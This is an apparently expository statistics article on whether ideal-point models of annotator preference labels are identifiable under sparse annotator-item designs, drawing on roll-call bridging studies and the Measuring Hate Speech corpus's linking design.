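# Sparse Annotator-Item Designs and the Identifiability of Ideal-Point Models of Preference Labels

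## Ideal points, items and the annotator-item graph

An ideal-point model is a statistical model of choice. It assigns each person and each option a location in the same space of possible preferences, and predicts that people tend to choose the option closer to them. A person's location is called their ideal point. In the simplest version, the space is a line, such as from left to right in politics or from terse to thorough in chatbot answers. The analyst can't observe the locations, so they infer them from who chose what.

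Carroll (2023), in *Ideal Point Estimation*, describes the method as a combination of spatial theories from economics and political science and psychometrics, which measures abilities and attitudes from people's answers to questions. Political scientists first developed it using votes in the US Congress and later applied it to courts, international bodies, surveys and social media. Legislatures suit the method well because nearly every member votes on nearly every motion.

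Developers of language models collect similar choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a function that scores responses, to many of these labels and then trains the language model towards higher scores. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) proposed reading such labels through an ideal-point model, so that disagreement between annotators can be treated as a difference in location and not only as noise. But each annotator usually labels only a few items, and few other people label the same ones. How much of the model can such data identify, and which extra assumptions or shared items would help?

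### From distance to log-odds

Let annotator $i$ have the ideal point $u_i$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and let item $j$ offer a choice between two responses located at $a_j$ and $b_j$. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, work through this case for the Yea and Nay positions of a motion. They assume that the value of an option to a person is minus the squared distance between the two, plus a random error. The annotator picks $a_j$ when its value is the higher, so everything depends on the difference between two squared distances:

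$$\|u_i-b_j\|^2-\|u_i-a_j\|^2 \;=\; 2(a_j-b_j)\cdot u_i-\left(\|a_j\|^2-\|b_j\|^2\right).$$

Each square on the left contains the term $\|u_i\|^2$, and the subtraction cancels it. Only a linear term in $u_i$ survives. Now let the errors follow extreme-value distributions, whose differences have a logistic distribution, with a noise scale $s_j$ for the item. The log-odds of choosing $a_j$ (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of choosing $b_j$) are then

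$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_j\cdot u_i-\alpha_j,\qquad \beta_j=\frac{2(a_j-b_j)}{s_j},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\|a_j\|^2-\|b_j\|^2}{s_j}.$$

The vector $\beta_j$ is the item's discrimination, which measures how strongly and in which direction the item separates annotators. The number $\alpha_j$ is its threshold. With normal errors, the same linear expression goes into a probit curve instead of a logistic one. Notation varies a good deal. For example, *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a plus sign before the threshold, which reverses its meaning.

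Suppose the space is a line from terse to thorough, with one response at 1, the other at −0.5, and a noise scale of 1. The discrimination is then 3 and the threshold 0.75. An annotator at 0.25, midway between the responses, is indifferent. An annotator at 1 chooses the more thorough response about 90% of the time, and one at 0 about 32% of the time. In more dimensions, the indifferent locations form a hyperplane halfway between the responses, and Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, point out that a noise-free answer shows which side of that hyperplane the person is on. They also stress that preferences in this model are not monotonic in an option's features, since a response can be too thorough as well as too terse. The log-odds are still linear in the annotator's location because the pair of responses is fixed.

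An item's two response locations and noise scale are $2d+1$ numbers, but the choice equation depends on them only through $d+1$ numbers. In the example, responses at 0.625 and −0.125 with half the noise would produce exactly the same choices. An analyst can therefore use labels to learn about an item's discrimination and threshold, but not the locations of its two responses.

The linear form also depends on the quadratic loss. If the analyst requires only that each person's utility has a single peak and is strictly concave, meaning that it falls ever more steeply away from the peak, then any placement of ideal points can fit any record of choices. This is because the two options of every item can be placed far to the left and far to the right of everyone, where a slightly lopsided utility lets any person prefer either option. The analysis below assumes the quadratic form.

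The Bradley-Terry form of standard reward models is a special case. If every annotator had the same ideal point $u$ and every item the same noise, the log-odds would reduce to $r(a_j)-r(b_j)$, where $r(x)$ is minus the squared distance from $u$ to $x$, up to scale. Each response would then have one score, and choice probabilities would depend on the difference in scores. Chen and colleagues interpret the usual reward model in roughly this way, treating the difference in rewards as a difference in distances.

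The other special case comes from educational testing. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, start from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are one number for the person minus one number for the question. On a line, the choice equation turns into this when all items share the same discrimination, since the analyst can then choose the unit of $u$ to make that discrimination 1:

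$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=u_i-\alpha_j.$$

In the Rasch model, the threshold is the location where the choice flips. The model makes the strong assumption that the two responses are the same distance apart, relative to the noise, and in the same direction in every item. Test items satisfy the direction requirement because a correct answer always indicates higher ability. In preference data, screen position often determines which response is $a$ and which is $b$, and swapping them reverses the sign of both item parameters. Somebody therefore has to decide for each item which response is, for instance, more cautious before the Rasch model can apply.

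### Identification, and the conventions of scale

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, put it as an implication: whenever two sets of parameters produce the same distribution of observations, they must be the same set. Read literally, the ideal-point model fails at once. Take any vector $c$ and any invertible matrix $H$, and replace

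$$u_i \to H^{-1}(u_i-c),\qquad \beta_j\to H^{\top}\beta_j,\qquad \alpha_j\to\alpha_j-\beta_j\cdot c.$$

Every log-odds stays where it was, and so does the probability of every possible record of choices.

In one dimension, the analyst can change the parameters in three ways without changing any prediction. The analyst can add 100 to every ideal point and adjust the thresholds to match (shift), double every ideal point and halve every discrimination (scale), or reverse the signs of all ideal points and discriminations, so that left becomes right (reflection). With more dimensions, the analyst can also rotate the axes or stretch one more than another. The choice among these versions matters little, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the analyst only has to settle on a convention.

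Identification requires $d(d+1)$ conventions, because the vector $c$ contains $d$ numbers and the matrix $H$ contains $d^2$. Clinton and colleagues give the same count and note that fixing the positions of $d+1$ people is enough. On a line that means two people, and Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1. On a plane it means three people, who must not lie on one straight line.

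The common alternative is to give the ideal points a mean of zero and a variance of one or, in several dimensions, an identity covariance matrix. This fixes shift and scale but leaves rotations and reflections undetermined, as Cui and Xu note. In one dimension only the reflection remains, and fixing the sign of a single well-chosen parameter rules it out. Bafumi and colleagues advise choosing a person who is clearly on one side. Among US Supreme Court justices, Antonin Scalia would work, while Sandra Day O'Connor, a centrist, could leave the two mirror-image solutions mixed together. The Rasch model sets all the discriminations equal to 1, which already fixes scale and direction, so only the shift remains undetermined.

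These ambiguities are harmless as long as a single choice of $c$ and $H$ applies to all annotators at once. Whether it does depends on which annotators labelled which items.

### Items and overlap

In preference data, an item is one prompt with one particular set of responses, though *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) calls each of the two compared objects an item. The pair is the natural unit for the ideal-point model because discrimination and threshold are both properties of the pair.

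Two annotators therefore overlap only if they judged the same responses. Suppose both receive a prompt asking whether to lend money to a brother again. A language model writes two new responses for each annotator, so one chooses between a blunt refusal and a list of options, and the other between two sympathetic responses. The two choices share only the prompt, so their discriminations and thresholds are separate unknowns. If the annotators answer differently, the difference may come from the annotators or from the responses they read. An analyst can connect the two choices by modelling discrimination and threshold as functions of the text, but the connection then depends on an assumption about the text instead of a shared item.

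A graph shows the pattern of overlap. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) describes the standard bipartite graph for rating data, with users on one side, items on the other, and an edge between a user and an item if and only if the user rated that item. The annotator-item graph is the same graph with annotators in place of users.

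Take five annotators and six items:

- Ada labels items 1 and 2.
- Ben labels items 2 and 3.
- Cleo labels items 1 and 3.
- Dan labels items 4 and 5.
- Eve labels items 5 and 6.

Density is the share of possible labels that exist, here 10 out of 30, or one third. Ada and Ben overlap on item 2, Ben and Cleo on item 3, Ada and Cleo on item 1, and Dan and Eve on item 5. Following edges from Ada, one can reach only Ben, Cleo and items 1 to 3. Ada and these five nodes form a component, and Dan, Eve and items 4 to 6 form another. A connected graph has only one component, so this graph is not connected.

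Under the Rasch model, adding 5 to the ideal points of Dan and Eve and to the thresholds of items 4, 5 and 6 changes none of the log-odds in the data, because each is a difference within one component. Shifting everyone by the same amount would preserve comparisons between people, but shifting one component alone changes Dan's position relative to Ada's. The data therefore don't determine whether Dan is far to the right of Ada, far to the left, or in the same place. With free discriminations, each component also has its own scale and reflection, so even the direction of the axis may differ between the two groups.

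The same thing happens in other kinds of graph. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) considers a judge who compares options 1, 2 and 3 with one another, and options 4, 5 and 6 with one another, but never compares across the two sets. The judge's scores for the first three can all rise together without changing the likelihood, though comparisons by other judges can tie the sets together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which concerns leaderboards for AI agents, draws its graph between benchmarks, models and the software scaffolds around them. It concludes that, in general, contrasts across disconnected components need additional assumptions. It also warns that regularisation (using priors or penalties to steady an estimate) can stabilise a weakly supported component but creates no evidence about a disconnected contrast. A penalty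 on large ideal points would put Dan and Ada on one scale, but the distance between them would come from the penalty.

Having Cleo label item 4 instead of item 1 connects the two groups without adding any labels. This new edge makes Cleo a bridging annotator, who labels items from both groups, and item 4 a bridging item, which both groups have labelled. Density is still one third and everyone still labels two items, but the graph is now a single chain from item 1 through Ada, item 2, Ben, item 3, Cleo, item 4, Dan, item 5 and Eve to item 6. So density is a poor guide to what a design can identify.

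However, if Cleo's labels turn out to be careless and we discard them, the graph becomes disconnected again. A node whose removal would disconnect a graph is called an articulation vertex. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports these vertices alongside the components, and it seems sensible to do the same for preference data.

A connected annotator-item graph is enough to identify the Rasch model, but not a model with free discriminations. Ten labels correspond to ten choice probabilities, while the one-dimensional model has five ideal points, six discriminations and six thresholds. Conventions remove two of these seventeen unknowns, but ten probabilities cannot determine the remaining fifteen.

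In the sparsest design, each item has a single annotator, so the graph is a set of disconnected stars, one per annotator. If the ideal points are free parameters and nothing more is known about the items, the labels provide no information about how any two annotators differ.

### Identification is not precision

A thought experiment distinguishes the two. Suppose all the annotators could relabel their own items without limit, with fresh errors each time and no memory of their earlier labels. The analyst would then know the probability behind every edge exactly. Any quantity that remained undetermined is unidentified, as Dan's distance from Ada is in the original design.

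Under the Rasch model, the distance between Ada and Ben is identifiable, but real annotators label each item only once, so the estimate is very imprecise. Even if the analyst knows the thresholds of items 1 and 2, any estimate of Ada's ideal point can take at most four values, because her two labels can form only four patterns. One label in the Rasch model carries at most a quarter of a unit of information about an ideal point, so the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of at least $2/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ labels. For two labels that is about 1.4, which is worse than guessing the mean for everyone if ideal points in the population have a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes at least 16 labels, and more if the items are badly matched to the person.

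More labels of the same kind cure imprecision. An unidentified contrast needs a different design, or an assumption.

### Four targets

An analyst may want any of four things from preference labels, and they differ a great deal in how much overlap they require.

1. The individual ideal points $u_i$. A personalised model needs these, or something equivalent.
2. The item parameters, $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$.
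3. The distribution of ideal points in the population, here $G$: how widely views spread, and whether they form camps.
4. The average preference on each item, which is the share of the population that would choose $a_j$ over $b_j$.

Fields differ in which parameters they want to estimate. Clinton and colleagues observe that students of roll calls almost always care about the ideal points, while psychometricians usually focus on the item parameters, which testers use to put different tests on a common scale. Carroll lists work by Jeffrey Lewis that estimates the distribution of voters' ideal points directly.

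Average preference is much the least demanding. Written in terms of the model, it is

$$\bar p_j=\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_j\cdot u-\alpha_j)}}\,dG(u),$$

but nobody needs the model to estimate it. If the annotators who label an item are a random sample of the population, the share who choose $a_j$ estimates $\bar p_j$, with no overlap between items at all. Even an item with a single label identifies its average preference in the formal sense, while measuring it about as badly as possible.

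Ordinary reward training also depends on this quantity. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses training on anonymous labels with a reward that is linear in the features of a choice. At the optimum, the labels enter only through the mean choice probability for each query, so any two populations with the same means lead to the same reward model.

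Populations with the same average preference can have little else in common. Take an item with discrimination 1 and threshold 0. If everyone sits at 0, the average preference is 50% because everyone is indifferent. If half the people sit at −3 and half at +3, the average is still 50%, but nearly everyone has a firm view. The average preference can also differ from the preference of a person at the mean location. If half the population sits at 0 and half at 4, about 74% of choices go to the first response, but a person at the mean of 2 would choose it 88% of the time.

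### Fixed and random effects

An analyst can treat the ideal points as fixed or random effects. Under fixed effects, each ideal point is a free unknown, like the item parameters. Clinton and colleagues count $nd+m(d+1)$ unknowns for $n$ people and $m$ items, before any conventions. Each new annotator adds $d$ unknowns, and they caution that the usual guarantees for maximum likelihood may then fail. Statisticians call parameters whose number grows with the sample incidental parameters. Under random effects, each ideal point is a draw from a population distribution $G$, usually a normal one, and the analyst averages over the possible draws instead of estimating each. New annotators then add data without adding parameters, and the relevant thought experiment involves endless new people from the same population instead of endless repeats by the same people. The analyst can afterwards estimate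 an individual's ideal point by combining that person's labels with $G$. When the labels are few, this pulls the estimate towards the population mean, which is called shrinkage.

Random effects can allow comparisons that the graph alone does not support. If Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve all come from one population with mean zero, the two components share an origin, and Dan's position can be compared with Ada's. Random assignment of annotators to items would justify assuming a common population, but the assumption would be hard to defend if, say, one group were nurses and the other programmers. Even with a common population, a normal distribution is symmetric, so left and right can be swapped in each component separately unless the coding of the items fixes a direction.

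Identifiability also depends on the assumed shape of $G$. With a normal distribution, only shift, scale and rotation remain ambiguous. Cui and Xu prove that if $G$ may take any form, exact identifiability fails for almost every set of item parameters, because a small change in the parameters can be offset by a matching change in $G$. They also prove that, under regularity conditions, the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of items. However, their setting has every person answer a large number of items, so the result offers little reassurance when annotators give two labels each.

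## Roll calls: a shared agenda, and bridges between legislatures

Unlike most annotators, legislators answer many of the same items. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, analyse 582 US Senate roll calls. The average senator cast 506 votes, so about 87 of the 100 senators voted on a typical roll call. Two senators who each cast 506 votes must both have voted on at least 430 of the roll calls (506 + 506 − 582).

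On a line, the model has 100 ideal points, 582 discriminations and 582 thresholds, and the two conventions of scale bring the total down to 1,262 unknowns. The record contains roughly 50,000 votes, or 40 per unknown. If all discriminations were about 1 and the ideal points had a standard deviation of 1, the large-sample formula would give each senator a standard error of at least $2/\sqrt{506}$, or 0.09. For a roll call, the same reasoning gives at least $2/\sqrt{87}$, or 0.21, for the threshold and for the discrimination. So the record locates senators more sharply than motions, simply because there are more motions than senators. (Small chambers with few votes are much less comfortable.)

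These are minimum errors, and the errors for some senators will be larger. If a senator is to the left of every motion's cut point (the location $\alpha_j/\beta_j$ where the choice flips), the votes show little about how far left that senator is. But a single dimension describes the chamber well. In Lewis and Tausanovitch's separate model for the Senate, one dimension correctly predicts 91.7% of votes, compared with 71.2% for the rule that everyone votes with the majority.

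### Two chambers with nothing in common

Now take a second chamber with an equally full record, but with no members and no motions in common with the first. The annotator-item graph then consists of two dense components. Let $u$ be a position on the first chamber's scale and $u'$ a position on the second chamber's own scale, and suppose that the true relation between them is $u=\delta_1+\delta_2u'$, with $\delta_2$ not zero. For any motion $j$ in the second chamber,

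$$\beta_ju_i-\alpha_j=\underbrace{\delta_2\beta_j}_{\beta'_j}\,u'_i-\underbrace{(\alpha_j-\delta_1\beta_j)}_{\alpha'_j}.$$

Every vote therefore has the same log-odds under $\beta'_j$ and $\alpha'_j$ on the second chamber's own scale as under $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ on the common scale. The likelihood of the combined record is a product of two factors, one per chamber, and neither contains $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$. Lewis and Tausanovitch prove this for the probit version of the model, where the algebra is identical.

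For example, suppose a member of the second chamber sits at 1 and votes on a motion with discrimination 2 and threshold 1, so the log-odds are 1. If an analyst doubles the chamber's scale and then moves it 3 to the right, the member sits at 5, the motion has discrimination 1 and threshold 4, and the log-odds are still 1. If the analyst does the same for every other member and motion, the chamber looks twice as polarised and far more conservative, but the probability of every vote stays the same.

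Giving each chamber a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the chambers have the same average and spread, and researchers usually want to find out whether they do.

### How many bridges are enough

On a line, only $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are missing. A single shared vote supplies both, as long as its discrimination is not zero. Each chamber's record gives the vote's parameters on that chamber's own scale, and rearranging the equation above gives

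$$\delta_2=\frac{\beta'}{\beta},\qquad \delta_1=\frac{\alpha-\alpha'}{\beta}.$$

A bridging member, who has voted in both chambers, supplies only one equation, $u=\delta_1+\delta_2u'$, for the two unknowns $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, so the analyst could still stretch or flip the second chamber's scale around that member. Two bridging members determine both unknowns if they sit at different positions, since the ratio of the differences between their positions on the two scales is $\delta_2$.

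In $d$ dimensions, the relation becomes $u=c+Hu'$, which has $d(d+1)$ unknowns. Each bridging member supplies $d$ equations, so $d+1$ members are enough if they are in general position. In two dimensions, for example, the three members can't lie on one line. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez, 2023) also gives $d+1$ as the number of members. A shared vote supplies $d+1$ equations, $\beta'=H^\top\beta$ and $\alpha'=\alpha-\beta\cdot c$, so $d$ shared votes are enough if their discrimination vectors are linearly independent.

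Mixing the two kinds of bridge helps less than one might expect. A bridging member's log-odds on a shared vote already agree across the two scales, so every pairing of a bridging member with a shared vote makes one equation redundant. With $k$ such members and $v$ such votes, up to the numbers just given, the count of undetermined quantities is

$$(d+1-k)(d-v).$$

The number of free parameters reaches zero only when the shared members alone, or the shared votes alone, are enough to fix them all. In two dimensions, two shared members and one shared vote supply seven equations for six unknowns but still leave one parameter free. Everyone off the line through the two shared members can slide parallel to the vote's dividing line, in proportion to their distance from the line through those members.

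The minimum number of bridges is enough for identification but can give a very imprecise estimate. Suppose each chamber locates the two bridging members with a standard error of 0.09. The error in $\delta_2$ is about 9% if the members are 2 units apart, but about 90% if they are 0.2 units apart, which makes the bridge close to useless.

The algebra also rests on assumptions about behaviour. Bridging members must not change their views when they change chambers. A shared vote must have the same discrimination and threshold on the common scale in both chambers. Both chambers must also vote on it with the same amount of noise, because discrimination is inversely proportional to noise. If the second chamber votes with twice the noise, the discrimination halves, and an analyst who assumes it is unchanged will estimate that chamber's spread at half its true value. Bridging members don't require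 equal noise across chambers if everyone in the second chamber has the same noise level, because the estimated discriminations of that chamber's own motions can adjust for it.

With the minimum number of bridges, the data can't contradict any of this. Extra bridges provide a check, because each should imply the same shift and stretch, but the check can only reveal disagreement between bridges. If every bridging member moved 0.3 to the right on arrival, the bridges would all imply the same wrong shift.

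### State legislators who moved to Congress

Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007), in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, used bridging members to compare four state legislatures with each other and with the US House of Representatives. They first placed each state's legislators on a separate scale using NOMINATE, a standard program for scaling roll calls. Members who served in several sessions or in both state chambers linked the sessions and chambers on that scale. They then placed House members on another scale, found the state legislators who had gone on to the House, and regressed their House scores on their state scores. They used the fitted line to convert the scores of the state's other legislators to the House scale.

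| State | Years | Legislators | Bridging members | Intercept ($\delta_1$) | Slope ($\delta_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1993–2004 | 241 | 14 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Florida | 1996–2005 | 334 | 9 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Pennsylvania | 1996–2004 | 342 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Michigan | 1996–2002 | 307 | 8 | 0.31 | 1.09 |

(The paper's own table appears to swap the headings for legislators and roll calls, and the counts here correct for that.)

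A legislator at 0.5 on the state's own scale is at about 0.57 on the common scale in Florida and 0.86 in Michigan. The common scale also allows comparisons between legislatures that the separate scales did not. California's median legislator was at −0.4, while the medians of the other three states were at 0.5 or 0.6. The distance between the two parties' medians ranged from 1.0 in Pennsylvania to 1.5 in California.

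No politician in the data served in two state legislatures, so the states are connected through Congress. Comparing California with Pennsylvania therefore relies on two estimated lines and includes the error of both. Pennsylvania's slope has a standard error of 0.07 and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.

For the bridging members, state and House scores correlate above 0.97 in every state. This is good evidence that these politicians kept their order and rough spacing, though two well-separated parties would produce a high correlation even if members changed positions within their party. The correlation would also be just as high if serving in Congress had shifted all of them equally in the same direction.

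A longer roll-call record yields more bridge legislators but gives each of them more time to change their views. Shor and colleagues knew of roll calls from all 50 states, but these covered only 1999 and 2000, and too few legislators moved to Congress in that time to serve as bridges.

### Bridging with positions and bills

Supreme Court justices rarely become senators, so comparisons across institutions need bridges other than people who served in both. Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, treats public positions as votes. The data cover 1950 to 2020 and include 42,415 observations of members of Congress taking a position on a Supreme Court case in a legal brief, public statement, roll call or tweet. Presidents took 1,320 positions on congressional roll calls and 681 on Court cases. Another 2,380 observations, of justices commenting on earlier cases in their opinions, provide links across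 time. There are also 689,460 ordinary votes in Congress and 84,115 on the Court, including 175 roll calls on legislation that was identical in the House and the Senate.

Bailey also uses logical relations between items. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the 1964 Act, so its cut point must lie further left. The data contain 277 congressional votes and 360 Court cases of this kind. An ordering is weaker than a shared item because it rules out some shifts and stretches of the scale without singling one out, but it doesn't require anyone to have voted twice.

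These links can change the estimates, as they do for the Supreme Court in the early 1970s. The widely used Martin-Quinn scores, which cover only the Court, assume that each year's cases come from the same distribution of cut points. They put the Court at a conservative peak at about the time it legalised abortion and banned the death penalty. In Bailey's estimates, the Court also moves right, but stays fairly liberal while hearing a liberal set of cases. If the cases move left and the justices don't, more of the votes will be conservative, and a model that assumes the mix of cases is constant will wrongly estimate that the justices moved right. An analyst who assumes that every annotator receives prompts from one distribution could likewise mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between annotators.

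Asmussen and Jo (2016), in *Anchors Away*, object to holding any legislator's position fixed, because many theories of Congress predict that members respond to elections and to changes in their districts. They use as bridges bills that appeared in identical form in more than one chamber or session. They pair a vote on one version with a vote on the other, or with members' choices about whether to cosponsor it. This lets them estimate positions in both chambers from 1991 to 2011 without assuming anything about how members' positions change. They must instead assume that identical bills present the same choice, which can be false if the political situation has changed. Declining to cosponsor a bill is also a much weaker signal than voting against it.

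### One scale, but does it mean the same thing?

The sharpest dispute about bridging concerns comparisons between legislators and the public. It dates to the 1970s, when the political scientist Christopher Achen objected that a high correlation between legislators' positions and their constituents' doesn't show that the two are close. Legislators' positions could reflect every difference between districts and still be far to the right of all of them. Measuring closeness requires a common scale, which researchers tried to build by asking survey respondents how they would vote on bills that Congress had already voted on. Joint scaling then fits one model to both groups, with the same item parameters.

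Lewis and Tausanovitch argue that a question put to both groups is a shared item only if the groups also translate their views into answers in the same way. A survey respondent makes a quick judgement from a few bullet points, with nothing at stake. A senator has staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and may know that a bill nominally about the environment is really about which districts get energy spending. An anchor set for annotators has to meet the same condition.

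They tested the assumption by fitting each dataset twice, once with common parameters for the bridging items and once with separate ones. In the Senate data, respondents had answered an average of 11 out of 27 questions about real roll calls. The joint model correctly predicted 81.4% of senators' votes on these roll calls, and the separate model 88.3%. For respondents, the figures were 75.9% and 76.0%. Respondents far outnumber senators, so they had more influence on the joint model's item parameters, which fit the senators less well as a result. A larger dataset, with 629 elected officials and 8,219 survey respondents, gave a similar result, with 82.3% for the officials under the joint model and 88.4% under the separate one.

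With this much data, a test can reject an assumption that is only slightly wrong, so the size of the error is more worrying than the rejection itself. In the Senate data, the joint model loses almost a third of the separate model's improvement over predicting the majority's choice. Lewis and Tausanovitch also calculated how far they could move the senators before the fit worsened by the same amount again. They could shift every senator by about half a standard deviation, or nearly double the senators' spread. Anyone who accepts the first misfit has little ground for ruling out those other placements, although the range isn't a confidence interval. The differences are large enough to change conclusions about who represents whom.

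Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites on the Same Scale?*, likewise warns that the standard approach "can suffer from potentially problematic pathologies". Jessee proposes a sensitivity check in which the analyst estimates item parameters from legislators alone and uses them to place the voters, then estimates them from voters alone and uses those to place the legislators. If both sets of positions resemble the joint estimates, the common scale is at least robust to which group's item parameters the analyst uses.

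In *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* (2015), Saiegh partly answers critics of joint scaling. He accepts that roll calls and opinion polls don't belong on one scale, and instead uses surveys that ask legislators and voters the same questions. In four Latin American countries, both groups placed themselves and the same parties and politicians on a left-right scale. This removes party discipline and vote trading from the comparison. Legislators in Brazil, Mexico and Peru were somewhat to the left of their voters, but the gap was too small to support claims of a disconnect.

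People can still use the same survey scale differently, as Saiegh's data show. On a scale from 1 to 10, Mexican legislators from the PRI party placed the rival PAN at 9.55 on average, while PAN legislators placed it at 7.4. Saiegh gives every respondent a personal shift and stretch, which the model estimates from where that person puts the common parties and politicians. This assumes that each party has one true location, which people perceive with a personal distortion plus noise. That seems more believable than assuming that people would answer a roll call and a poll identically. But it requires several extra ratings per person, which an annotator with two labels can't supply.

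Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, asked whether some voters share legislators' item parameters even if others don't. They reanalysed 2008 data on 32,800 survey respondents and 550 members of Congress. Their model keeps all the legislators in one cluster with common item parameters, and assigns each voter either to that cluster or to another with different parameters. About 73% of voters shared the legislators' parameters. This is compatible with what Lewis and Tausanovitch found in other data, because a test of whether everyone shares the same parameters should fail if about 27% of people don't. The critics were right not to assume that all voters share the legislators' parameters, but most voters may still be comparable with legislators.

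The 73% may be too low or too high. Shiraito and colleagues note that their method tends to produce too many clusters, so some of the remaining 27% may not differ in any way that matters. The method can also miss real differences. Suppose a group of voters interprets every bill as more left-wing than legislators do, by the same amount on the common scale. The model can reproduce their answers with the legislators' item parameters by moving these voters' ideal points to the right, and would then wrongly count them as comparable. Response patterns reveal items that function inconsistently, but not a distortion that shifts or stretches all of them together.

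### Which members really act as bridges?

Researchers usually assume which members are bridges, but Lipman and colleagues estimate it. They divide the votes of the US House from 1973 to 2014 into procedural votes and votes on final passage, and give each member an ideal point for each kind. The prior puts some probability on the two points being exactly equal, which would make the member a bridge. The model estimates each member's probability of being a bridge along with the ideal points. In one dimension, the model needs at least two bridges, and they found far more in every House.

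The bridges are not a random sample of members. Belonging to the majority party helped predict who was a bridge in 15 of the 21 Houses, and in 14 of those it raised the odds, by a factor of between 3 and 435. Members from swing districts were less likely to be bridges. In most of the Houses where district voting mattered for Democrats, a five-point increase in the local Republican vote cut a Democrat's odds by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.2. For Republicans, a higher local Republican vote raised the odds. This fits the idea that members from swing districts follow their party on procedure but their voters on the final bill. Moderates from competitive seats would therefore be a poor choice for connecting these two sets of votes, even though they might look like natural bridges between the parties.

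Estimating which members are bridges is a clear improvement on naming them in advance, because a few members who move no longer distort the whole scale. But it still can't detect a movement that all members share. If every member stood 0.3 further right on procedural votes than on final passage, the estimated thresholds of the procedural votes would shift to offset the difference, and the model would classify every member as a bridge.

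## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus: linking 11,143 annotators through shared comments

Legislators share an agenda because of how their institution works, but annotators share items only if somebody plans it, as in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labeled by 11,143 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Each annotator received 26 comments, or about 0.05% of the total, but the design still lets an analyst put all the annotators on one scale.

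The corpus has the same linking problem as preference data, although its annotators rated single comments instead of choosing between responses. Each comment is an item, and annotators answered ten survey questions about it, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence.

### Building the links

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built the corpus as follows:

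1. They picked reference comments to illustrate levels of speech from support for a group to calls for genocide. There were 70 in the end, ten for each of seven levels.
2. They sorted the other comments by predicted hatefulness and formed groups of four that spanned the range.
3. They put each group into four randomly chosen batches, so that four people would rate every comment in it.
4. They completed each batch with six reference comments, spread over the six levels other than neutral. A batch therefore had 20 original comments (five groups) and six reference comments.
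5. They gave each annotator one batch.

An annotator shares four comments with each of about 15 other people through the groups. The reference comments add far more links. If each batch contains one randomly chosen comment from the ten at each of the six levels, two annotators share at least one reference comment with probability $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. Two annotators who share none almost certainly both share comments with some third person.

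This explains why Kennedy and colleagues found that the network of annotators and comments had a single component, with nodes an average of 3.6 edges apart and at most six (the diameter). Two annotators are two edges apart if they share a comment, and four if they don't but each shares one with the same third annotator. An original comment is one edge from its annotators, so two original comments are at most six edges apart.

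The reference comments also keep the network connected when annotators are excluded. Kennedy and colleagues excluded 31.6% of the annotators, for reasons such as answering too fast or too randomly, and kept 7,619. If annotators were excluded at random, about 10% of the original comments would be left with one annotator or none, and would no longer link anybody. But each reference comment still had between 500 and 1,200 ratings. The public release uses a slightly different selection, with 135,556 ratings of 39,565 comments by 7,912 annotators, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. Anyone who filters it further should check the components again.

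### One severity for each annotator

Kennedy and colleagues analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to more than two kinds of parameter. Let $P_{ijqk}$ be the probability that annotator $i$ gives comment $j$ answer $k$ on question $q$, where higher answers indicate more hate. Then

$$\log\frac{P_{ijqk}}{P_{ijq,k-1}}=\theta_j-s_i-\delta_q-\tau_{qk}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $s_i$ the severity of the annotator, $\delta_q$ the difficulty of the question, and $\tau_{qk}$ the extra difficulty of moving from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$. The estimated question difficulties run from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. Severe here means needing more convincing before reporting hate. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers by about 2.7. For a single yes-or-no question, this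 is the ordinary Rasch model with $u_i=-s_i$ and, apart from a constant for the question, $\alpha_j=-\theta_j$.

The model assumes that annotators differ only in severity. They may disagree about where hate speech begins, but the model treats any disagreement about which of two comments is more hateful as noise. Kennedy and colleagues rejected models with free discriminations because the parameters would no longer separate cleanly. The assumption is plausible for a scale whose most extreme level is genocide, but much less so for preference data, where people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

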